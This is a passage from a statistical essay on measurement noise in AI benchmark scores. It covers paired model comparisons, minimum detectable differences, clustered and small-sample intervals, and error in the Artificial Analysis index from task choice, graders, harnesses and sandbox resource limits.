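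With 70 tasks, three attempts at each and *B* = *W* = 0.12 for both models, the standard error of the gap is 6.8 points if we ignore the pairing. It falls to 5.3 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 3.9 with a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation were perfect, the error would be 3.4, all of it from run-to-run noise.

Successive versions from one developer should have some of the highest correlations, because they tend to share training data and methods and so solve the same tasks. Even rival systems overlap a great deal. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail the same 51, so any two of them can differ only on the remaining 164.

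The effect of pairing is easiest to see with one attempt per task. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails then affect the gap. Call the two counts *a* and *b*. The gap is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately √(*a* + *b*)/*n*. Suppose a new version scores 2 points above the old one on 500 tasks, a net gain of 10 tasks:

- If it solves 30 tasks that the old version fails and fails 20 that the old version solves, the gap is 10/√50 = 1.4 standard errors. Chance could easily produce that.
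- If it solves 12 new tasks and loses 2, the gap is 10/√14 = 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to put down to chance.

The published scores would be the same in both cases. Pairing requires results for each task, so a reader who has only the two totals can't do it.

Checking whether the error bars of two scores overlap is a poor test of whether the scores differ. In the 70-task example, each score has a 95% interval of ±9.4 points, so the bars separate only when the gap exceeds 18.7 points. A proper test without pairing needs a gap of 13.3 points, because independent errors partly cancel and the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, not twice. With pairing and a correlation of 0.9, the test needs only 7.6 points. Gaps between 7.6 and 18.7 points would therefore look like ties on the error bars even though the paired test finds them statistically significant.

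Shorter bars can mislead in the opposite direction, by separating when the difference is not significant. Epoch AI's main plots of single benchmarks show bars of one standard error either side of the score, based on 16 runs for most models on the science test GPQA Diamond. Two such bars separate when the scores are 2 standard errors apart, but an unpaired test needs a gap of 2.8 for significance. Bars based on reruns alone are shorter still. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's use of such intervals because they leave out the choice of tasks.

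### When noise in the answers is the larger part

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured these quantities for every pair of models on many benchmarks, covering more than 100,000 pairs and millions of results on individual questions. For each pair, Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions (*B*₁ + *B*₂ − 2*C*), from prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of the answers (*W*₁ + *W*₂).

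Wang's main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same model, and there data noise contributed about one sixth as much standard error as prediction noise.

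Repeats help much more when judging the gap between two models than when judging a single score, because subtracting 2*C* removes much of the between-task variance but none of the within-task variance. In the 70-task example, going from one attempt to ten reduces the standard error of a single score from 5.9 to 4.3 points, and that of the gap between two models with a correlation of 0.9 from 6.1 to 2.6 points. This is compatible with the finding by Vrdoljak and colleagues that the choice of tasks matters most, since they measured single scores after averaging five runs.

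Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, show what pairing and averaging can each contribute. They apply to two typical models that solve about half of the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
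| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In the SWE-bench comparison, with pairing alone, one training run led the other by 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model in training), the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors.

Wang also found a rule of thumb for the case where each model answers every question once. The paired standard error of the gap is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), while an unpaired comparison would give about 1.4 times as much. Wang explains the rule with a statistical model in which many solve rates lie near 0 or 1 and two similar models have the same rate on each question. *B* and *W* are then both *p*(1 − *p*)/2, the between-task part of the gap cancels, and the two *W*s add up to *p*(1 − *p*). The even split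 in the 70-task example matches this statistical model. With the rule, a reader who has only published scores can roughly estimate the noise. For two models near 60% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.3 points to be significant.

The finding covers only benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, and Wang made no allowance for related questions. It also depended on temperature for CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program does, where data noise was larger than prediction noise at 0.2 but smaller at 0.8. Averaging can reveal differences too small to matter. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has 61%, enough repeats will show a significant difference. Yet both could get nearly every question right by answering many times and taking a majority vote.

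### The smallest gap a test can find

A significance test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will fall short half of the time, because noise is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. To succeed in 80% of cases, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

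minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the gap. For two models that each solve about 60% of 70 tasks, with *B* = *W* = 0.12, the minimum detectable differences in points are:

| Attempts per task | Unpaired | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Paired, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2 | 20.1 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 7.3 |

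A test this small can detect only large improvements. If the true gap is half the minimum detectable difference, the test detects it only 29% of the time. When it does, the measured gap is larger than the true one, because only results above 1.96 standard errors count as significant.

Miller recommends doing this calculation before running a test, and also uses it to work out how many questions a test needs. In the worked example, the test has to detect a 3-point gap between two models whose solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, assuming no randomness in the answers. Miller gets 969 questions by using 1/9 for the variance of the difference. This seems to be a slip, because Miller's own formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. The assumption of no randomness affects the result far more. With one ordinary attempt per question, *W*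 is 1/6 for each model, and the same test needs about 3,600 questions.

The same arithmetic leads to Miller's advice to report the standard error and the number of questions with each score. In an invented comparison, one model leads by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 mathematics questions and trails by about 3 points on each of two other tests. Only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant. The other two tests have fewer questions, and one of them asks the same 250 questions in ten languages.

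Bjarnason and colleagues apply the 2.8 rule to reruns. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These counts include only run-to-run noise, so they apply only to differences on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Generalizing to similar tasks adds between-task variance. If *B* is 0.12 and the correlation is 0.9, that part of the variance is 0.024/500, and the minimum detectable difference can't fall below 1.9 points however many runs one makes. Under those assumptions, 36 runs of each agent could establish a 1-point lead on the benchmark's own tasks but not on similar tasks in general.

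### Tasks that come in groups

All of these formulas divide by *n* because they treat the tasks as independent draws. But many benchmarks include several questions about one text or several tasks from one software project. A model that misreads the text may get all of its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. To the ordinary variance, one adds a term for every pair of different questions in the same group:

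SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on the two questions and *s̄* is the average score. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | What the groups are | Clustered error as a multiple of the ordinary one |
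|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 1.10 |

For a comparison of two models, the same formula applies to the task-by-task differences.

When all groups are the same size, the variance can be calculated with a shortcut from survey research called the design effect. With *m* tasks per group and a correlation *ρ* between tasks in the same group, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing names and numbers. The correlation between variants was 0.74. For 100 problems made from 10 templates, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so they give a score about as precise as 13 independent problems would.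 Scores on such sets had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for sets of 100 problems from 100 templates. The difference is larger than the shortcut predicts, mostly because drawing 100 different templates from a limited supply makes those sets more alike.

Tasks from one software project have much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, which draws on 12 projects, the project accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance in results. But many tasks can come from the same project. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random increased the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu estimates that those 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones.

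Clustered methods fail when there are only a few groups, because the data then contain almost no information about how groups differ. Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, but only 53% of them contained the right score when there were two projects, and none did when there was one. Taking *ρ* from other models' earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly raised coverage to 94% or 95%. AA-Briefcase, whose 91 tasks come from only four simulated projects, is the component of the Artificial Analysis index most exposed to this problem.

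### Intervals for small tests

The 1.96 in a 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which guarantees a normal curve only as the number of results grows large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions are often too small to rely on the theorem.

The failure is most obvious near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model solves none of 40 problems. The estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/40) = 0, so the interval contains only 0%, as if 40 failures proved that the model could never succeed. If the model solves three, the interval runs from −0.7% to 15.7%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

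Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true scores. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true score too rarely.

They recommend two replacement intervals for a test with one right-or-wrong answer per question. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, where the standard error is calculated from *p* instead of the measured score. The Bayesian credible interval starts from the assumption that all true scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After *S* successes in *n* tasks, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution, and the interval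 covers its middle 95%. For no successes in 40 tasks, the Wilson interval is 0% to 8.8% and the Bayesian interval is 0.1% to 8.6%. For three successes in 40, the Wilson interval is 2.6% to 19.9%.

Grouped questions and paired comparisons need more elaborate Bayesian models. In the simulations, only these models kept the right coverage on small tests. The model for grouped questions gives each group its own solve rate and estimates how much the rates vary. It can also handle repeats by treating each task as a group and its attempts as the members.

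How much the choice of interval matters depends on the score. For 42 successes in 70 tasks, the normal interval (48.5% to 71.5%) and the Wilson interval (48.3% to 70.7%) are nearly the same. Wang considers the normal approximation good enough above about 100 questions. For a model that solves 60% of a 70-task test, ignoring the noise from the choice of tasks or pooling the runs causes a much larger error than using the normal approximation. But the normal interval is unsuitable for a model that solves only two or three problems out of 40.

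## How much noise the whole index carries

Averaging over nine evaluations cancels some of the luck, just as averaging over many tasks does. If the errors of the components are independent, each component adds its variance to the total, multiplied by the square of its weight:

Var(index) = *w*₁² × SE₁² + *w*₂² × SE₂² + … + *w*₁₀² × SE₁₀²

Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 tasks and a weight of 15%. If a model solves 59% of the tasks, its score has a standard error of up to √(0.59 × 0.41/70), or 5.9 percentage points. Multiplying this by the weight gives 0.88 index points, and the square of that, 0.78, is added to the sum.

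### The error of one model's score

Artificial Analysis published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort on four of the task-based tests. Version 5.0.1 of the index kept the same weights and only regraded CritPt, so those scores can be used in a worked example. The calculation assumes a score of 50%, which gives the largest possible variance, for every component without a published Opus score except GDP.pdf, where the best model scored 33%.

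The calculation also assumes that Opus either always or never solves a given task, so repeats don't reduce the variance. This gives the largest error that the scores allow for independently chosen tasks:

| Component | Score used | Standard error | In index points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 5.9 points | 0.88 | 34% |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 7.7 points | 0.77 | 26% |
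| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 4.3 points | 0.65 | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 50% (assumed) | 6.2 points | 0.62 | 16% |
| GDP.pdf | 33% (assumed) | 4.7 points | 0.24 | 2% |
| AA-Briefcase | 1796 Elo | 20 Elo (assumed) | 0.15 | 1% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 1.5 points | 0.15 | 1% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 50% (assumed) | 2.0 points | 0.10 | under 1% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 50% (assumed) | 0.9 points | 0.09 | under 1% |
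| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 50% (assumed) | 1.3 points | 0.06 | under 1% |
| **Whole index** | **58** | | **1.5** | **100%** |

The standard error of the total is about 1.5 index points, so the 95% interval is roughly 55 to 61. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra also gives 1.5. If half of each test's variance comes from luck on individual attempts, the repeats reduce the standard error to 1.2.

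The four coding and science tests have only 40 to 132 tasks each, and they account for half of the index's weight but about 95% of its variance. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15% of the weight and about half a percent of the variance, so doubling the number of questions from 3,000 to 6,000 would lower the total error by only 0.002 points. The nine tests contain 5,156 tasks in total, but the index is only about as precise as a single test of 1,060 questions.

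For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis publishes an interval of −10 to +11 Elo points around Opus's rating. It doesn't state the confidence level, but if it is 95%, the standard error is about 5 Elo points, or 0.04 index points. That looks too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has an interval of −7 to +8, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has ±11, even though both did the same 91 tasks. The older model has probably been through more comparisons, which would make its rating more precise without adding any tasks.

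A similar test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, has wider intervals. It has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and its interval for Opus 5.5 is ±26. A test of the same kind with 91 tasks would have an interval of about ±40, so the table uses a standard error of 20 Elo points. This choice makes little difference to the total. The index error would still be 1.5 with the published AA-Briefcase interval, and would rise only to 1.7 with a standard error of 100 Elo points.

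Whether the errors are independent matters more. If all the component errors always went in the same direction, the total error would be 3.7 points instead of 1.5. That is unlikely, because different people wrote most of the tests. But the two Terminal-Benches come from overlapping teams, and Artificial Analysis runs both in the same harness. If both included too many tasks that suit one model, their errors would add up rather than cancel. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors would raise the total to 1.7. Faults that affect several tests, such as an unreliable connection to the model during the week of testing, would have a similar effect.

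Once models solve a test's tasks fairly often, the ordinary statistics apply, however hard the tasks are. Opus solved 61% of the CritPt hard subset, so its score there has the same sampling error as 61% on any other test with 40 independent tasks. One defence of small tests is that their tasks are too hard to solve by guessing, so each success means more. Wang accepts this for a model's first solution to an important open problem, where a sample of one would be enough.

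### The error of a gap between two versions

When two versions attempt the same tasks, part of the error cancels. How much cancels depends on the share of the variance that lies within tasks and on the correlation between the two versions' solve rates. Artificial Analysis would have to calculate both from its task-level results. The main calculation here uses illustrative values, assuming that half of the variance lies within tasks and that the correlation is 0.8.

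They are not arbitrary, though. With one attempt per task, they make the standard error from the choice of tasks 0.45 times the standard error from the randomness of the answers, which is in line with Wang's results on MATH500.

The variance of the gap on each component is *V* × (0.2 + 1/*K*), where *V* is the component's variance in the table above, in index points, and *K* is the number of attempts per task. The factor in parentheses is 1.2 for one attempt, 0.53 for three and 0.4 for five. AA-Briefcase counts here as a test with one attempt. Adding up the components gives a total variance of 1.18 and a standard error of 1.1 index points.

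| What the error covers | Standard error of the gap | 95% range | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns of the same tasks only | 0.85 | ±1.7 | 2.4 |
| Other tasks of the same kind, paired | 1.1 | ±2.1 | 3.0 |
| Other tasks, unpaired, largest possible variance | 2.1 | ±4.2 | 6.0 |

The middle row is the most useful for judging whether a new version is better at this kind of work. A measured gap has to exceed about 2.1 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the true gap has to be about 3 points for the index to detect it 80% of the time. The last row gives the result of treating the two scores as unrelated and assuming the worst about both.

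The difference between two scores is slightly noisier for a reader who sees only whole numbers. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which raises the middle figure from 1.09 to 1.16.

Other assumptions give these standard errors for the paired gap, in index points:

| Share of variance within tasks | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
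| 25% | 1.44 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

The minimum detectable difference therefore ranges from 2.4 to 4.0 points. A higher correlation always lowers it, but by less when most of the variance comes from luck on individual attempts. None of these combinations lets the index reliably detect a true gap of one point.

The table also shows why a leaderboard can't give each model a single error bar for every comparison. The error in a score difference shrinks as the correlation between the two models rises. With an even split of the variance, a 2-point gap is 2.0 standard errors for two models from the same family with a correlation of 0.9, but only 1.5 for two competing models with a correlation of 0.5. Wang recommends that leaderboard builders instead measure the noise for every pair of models and release results for each question so that others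 can do the same.

### What Artificial Analysis has stated about its error

The announcement of version 5 gives no margin of error for index totals, although Artificial Analysis publishes intervals for Elo ratings. For earlier versions of the index, the company appears to have estimated a 95% interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats for some models.

An estimate from repeated runs covers only run-to-run noise, and it is plausible as a measure of that noise. If half of the variance in version 5.0.1 lies within tasks, the 95% interval for a rerun of one model is ±1.2 points. The interval would be below ±1 point if no more than 36% of the variance lay within tasks.

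But with the same even split, the interval for other tasks of the same kind would be ±2.4 points. The gap between two scores that each have an interval of ±1 point would have an interval of ±1.4 points.

The old figure also doesn't apply to the current index, which uses different tests. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the 12,000-question MMLU-Pro and the 30-problem mathematics test that it ran ten times. To make a new estimate, someone would have to run the current tests repeatedly and separately calculate the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

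### What more precision would cost

More attempts and more tasks both reduce the noise, but their costs differ greatly. Artificial Analysis reports an average cost per index task of $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5, $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, all at max effort. These averages cover different kinds of work, and a long terminal task may well cost more than a factual question. The amounts below are rough estimates because they apply the average to every attempt.

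The four coding and science tests in the index have 308 tasks, which take 1,004 attempts per model. Under the same assumptions as before, expanding them would have these effects on the gap between two versions:

| Change to the four tests | Extra attempts per model | Extra cost, Opus 5.5 | Extra cost, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1.09 |
| One more attempt per task | 308 | $3,100 | $390 | 1.02 |
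| Twice as many attempts per task | 1,004 | $10,100 | $1,300 | 0.93 |
| Twice as many tasks | 1,004 | $10,100 | $1,300 | 0.80 |
| 16 attempts per task | 3,924 | $39,400 | $5,000 | 0.82 |

Attempting each task sixteen times, as Epoch AI does for most models on GPQA Diamond, would reduce the noise here slightly less than doubling the number of tasks, and would take almost four times as many extra attempts.

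The table leaves out the cost of writing new tasks, which can be high when scientists or software maintainers write them. But that cost arises only once, while the cost of running attempts recurs with every new model. At Opus prices, doubling the number of tasks instead of increasing the attempts to 16 saves about $95 per new task each time Artificial Analysis tests a model. If a task cost $3,000 to write, the savings would cover that after about 32 such models. With cheaper models, it would take much longer.

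Adding tasks also changes the test, so older models have to be retested before their scores are comparable. A company can add attempts without changing the test, and can do so for only the two models whose scores are close.

One more attempt at a Terminal-Bench-Science task reduces the variance of the gap about 440 times as much as one more attempt at an AA-Omniscience question, so it is the better use of money unless it costs more than about 440 times as much.

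Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per index task at low effort, about a tenth of what it costs at max, so the same money would pay for about ten times as many attempts. But it scores 35 at low effort, compared with 58 at max. Comparing two versions at low effort would measure the difference between them more precisely, but at a setting that people with the hardest work are unlikely to choose.

Repeating the same tasks can't by itself make the index precise enough to detect a one-point difference in general ability at tasks of this kind. Even with unlimited attempts on all nine evaluations, the standard error of the gap would be 0.68 points and the minimum detectable difference 1.9 points. Detecting a true one-point gap 80% of the time would take about nine times as many tasks in every evaluation, and a two-point gap would take 2.3 times as many. Establishing a one-point difference on only the existing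 tasks would take about six times as many attempts at each.

Changing the weights alone would reduce the noise. If Artificial Analysis moved most of the weight to AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the standard error would shrink to a fraction of a point. The index would then measure precisely how well models answer short questions, but it would give less weight to the long coding, research and office tasks it now emphasises.

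### Why the top score is partly luck

If ten models are equally capable, their scores will still differ because of noise, and the model with the most favorable error will come first. An error that raises or lowers all ten scores together doesn't affect their order. Under the assumptions above, the remaining error is 0.77 points per model (1.09 divided by √2).

The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ten models were equally good, noise would therefore put the highest score about 1.2 index points above the group's average and the lowest about 1.2 points below it, a typical spread of 2.4 points. The leader's expected advantage over the average from luck would be 0.4 points with two equal models and 1.4 points with twenty.

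The models on the real leaderboard are not all equally good. In October, according to Artificial Analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and the next one, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50, 8 points behind the leader, Opus. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Luck matters more for the order of the models immediately behind Opus, which scored 57 and 55.

When true abilities differ, one can estimate how much of a high score is luck. Suppose the true scores of a group of leading models average 54 with a standard deviation of 2. With a noise of 0.77 points, the best estimate for a model that scored 58 keeps 87% of its distance from the average:

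54 + (2²/(2² + 0.77²)) × (58 − 54) ≈ 57.5

About half a point of the model's score is probably luck, and the model would likely lose it on a fresh set of tasks. The correction grows when the models are closer together or the test is noisier.

This effect is stronger for single components. Six different models led at least one of the nine evaluations in October. This partly reflects real specialisation, but a group of similar models would also produce several leaders by chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite being 12 points behind Opus on the whole index. Its lead of about 3 percentage points over GPT-6.2 Astra on that test is only 0.7 standard errors under the assumptions used here.

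Testing the same model at several effort settings creates more chances for a lucky result. The fifteen highest entries on Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase leaderboard come from only ten models, because some appear at two or three settings. On the CritPt hard subset, GPT-6 Astra got its leading score of 72% at high effort, which is not its highest setting. More reasoning may have hurt it on these problems, but with only 40 problems, the order of the settings could also be due to chance. A model's best result from several settings therefore tends to be slightly too high.

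### False alarms when comparing many pairs

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of comparisons between equal models. That rate is tolerable for one planned comparison, but ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equal, on average about two pairs would appear significantly different, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 63%. Fifteen equal models form 105 pairs, about five of which would appear significantly different.

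The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. For 45 pairs, each test uses a level of 0.11%, so a gap has to exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. This raises the required gap on the index from 2.1 to about 3.5 points. The stricter threshold also lowers the power of each test, so it misses more real differences.

Component scores cause the same problem within a single release. If a new version is no better or worse than its predecessor on any of nine independent tests, there is still a 37% chance that at least one will show a significant change. A developer looking for an improvement will often find one, and a critic is just as likely to find a decline. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests requires a difference of 2.77 standard errors on each, which is about 12 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science under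 the assumptions above.

Whether a reader needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how they chose the comparison. A reader who decided before the release to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on the overall index is making one comparison and can use the ordinary 2.1-point threshold. A reader who scans the leaderboard and picks the most striking gap has implicitly made all the other comparisons too, and needs the higher, corrected threshold.

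## Errors that more reruns do not remove

If a grader rejects a correct answer because of its format, it will probably reject the same answer on every rerun. This systematic error, or bias, shifts the average score, so averaging over more runs does not remove it.

Suppose a systematic error adds *b* to the measured gap between two versions, and run-to-run noise has a standard error of *s*. After *k* runs of the whole index, the typical error is

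√(*b*² + *s*²/*k*)

With a shift of one index point and the 0.85 points of rerun noise worked out earlier, the typical error is 1.3 points after one run and 1.04 after ten, and it never falls below 1. More runs still narrow the confidence interval, but around the wrong value. A 95% interval based only on rerun noise would contain the true gap 78% of the time after one run and 4% of the time after ten.

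An error that shifts both versions' scores equally cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, relies on this when an AI judge rates a model before and after further training. The judge's blind spots cancel if they are the same both times, but the comparison will miss a change that lies entirely within them. The errors that matter most here are therefore those that affect one version more than the other.

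Faulty tasks cause a mild form of error that reruns do not remove. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. If no correct solution can pass a broken task, both versions fail it on every attempt, so a 10-point gap on the sound tasks shrinks to 7 points on the whole test, but the order of the two versions stays the same.

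### Graders

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its agreement with human judgment. The same revision, version 4.1.1, also corrected the grader for τ³-Banking, a test of AI agents that was then in the index. The old grader had marked some successful attempts as failures when the model ran into trouble and recovered. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points in the revision, while most models moved by less than a point. It therefore gained at least 1.7 points relative to most other models, although the models themselves had not changed.

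The highest-scoring models seem to have gained more than most from the revision. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the launch of Claude Opus 5, gives that model 61 points, and it had 63 after the revision. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points, and in August that model was in line with a score of 61. One possible reason is that a grader that wrongly rejects a fixed share of correct answers lowers the scores of strong models the most. If it rejects 5% of correct answers, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly loses 3 percentage points, and one that answers 20% correctly loses 1.

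Automatic checks can be biased too. SciCode, a scientific programming test in the index until October, gave programs 60 seconds to run and counted correct code as wrong if it took longer. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds in September. Before that, a new model version that wrote more thorough but slower programs would have lost points on every run.

In November, Artificial Analysis adopted grading improvements from CritPt's developers in version 5.0.1 of its index and regraded every model on that test. CritPt has 40 problems with five attempts each, so each model has 200 results, each worth 0.05 index points. If the new grader accepted two more attempts from a model with an unrounded score of 58.4, the model's published score would rise from 58 to 59. A one-point rise between October and November, for Claude Opus 5.5 or any other model, can therefore come from the regrade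 alone. Comparisons within version 5.0.1 don't have this problem because every score uses the new grading.

GPT-5.6 Luna now grades HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, which make up 30% of the index. For the first two, it checks responses against a reference answer, which limits grading errors. GDP.pdf is more sensitive to these errors because one wrong verdict on any of about 13 criteria fails the whole attempt. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of the criteria a model has met, only 0.99¹³, or 88%, of the model's perfect attempts still count as perfect. A true all-pass score of 33% would become 29%, lowering the index by 0.2 points.

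Judges may also favour work from their own model family. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers on AA-Briefcase for that reason, but FrontierCode uses a single OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, to apply its rubric. Any such preference should largely cancel in a comparison of two OpenAI versions, but not in a comparison of an OpenAI model with an Anthropic model.

### How much of the error a judge can cause

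Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated what the choice of judge contributes to the error of a score. One experiment used AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which a judge decides whether a model's response is safe. Four models answered 36 prompts, which gave 141 usable responses. Three AI judges then rated every response, with five wordings of the instructions and eight repetitions of each rating. Because every judge saw every response under every wording, Messing could separate the sources of variance:

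| Source | Share of the variance of the average rating |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three judge-related sources add up to 73%. Repeating the same rating by the same judge mattered very little. Writing *N* for the number of responses and *M* for the number of judges, the largest terms in Messing's formula have the form

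Var = σ²(responses)/*N* + σ²(judges)/*M* + σ²(responses × judges)/(*NM*) + …

Adding judges reduces the second term, but adding responses does not. Three judges with three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while the full set of repetitions cut it by only a further 5% at 120 times the cost.

A conventional standard error counts just the spread across responses. In Messing's safety and political-ideology experiments, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the full one, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large as the usual calculation suggests. (Kaplan quotes the shortfall as 40% to 60%, but Messing's current figures are higher.)

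Not every error in the Intelligence Index should be multiplied by two or three, however. Messing's interval allows for the possibility of having chosen other judges, so, as Messing notes, it is too wide for a reader who only wants to know which version does better under the judges actually used. The safety ratings also depended on borderline cases, on which judges disagree. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which was graded with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt under 3%. Programs grade about 40% of the index by weight, and the larger correction applies to AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and GDP.pdf.

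### Harness, sandbox and servers

Some models work better with one harness than with another. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older edition with 89 tasks. After allowing for the general strength of each model and each harness, a model's score in a particular harness was still typically 3.5 percentage points above or below the expected score. The intervals on the benchmark's own leaderboard reflect only variation between reruns, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the harness effect is included, the intervals overlap for all 16 pairs. Overlap is a weak test of a difference, but the change shows how much uncertainty the narrower intervals leave out.

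A standard error of 3.5 points for each model becomes 3.5 × √2 ≈ 4.9 points for the gap between two models. Artificial Analysis runs both current Terminal-Benches in mini-swe-agent, and together they carry 25% of the index's weight. If a model's fit with that harness affects both tests equally, it adds a standard error of 1.2 points (25% of 4.9) to the gap on the index. Combining this with the 1.1 points from runs and tasks gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which raises the gap needed for significance from 2.1 to 3.2 points. The higher threshold applies to claims about command-line work in general, not to claims about work in mini-swe-agent. Successive versions from one developer probably behave similarly, so the effect on their gap should be smaller.

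Many agent products shorten or summarise the history of a task as it grows. Artificial Analysis runs mini-swe-agent without this, so the model always has its full transcript. If a new version improved mainly at working from summaries, its score would show little of that improvement.

The computer that a model works on matters as well. Segato (2026), in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, reports experiments at Anthropic that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard limit and shut down any attempt that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system was more lenient. The researchers then ran the same model in the same harness on the same tasks under six resource limits:

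| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts it saved would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The additional memory let the model use methods that were impossible before. On a task that involves fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and finish. Testing two versions under the same limit therefore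 doesn't guarantee that the error cancels when their scores are compared, because the new version may approach tasks differently.

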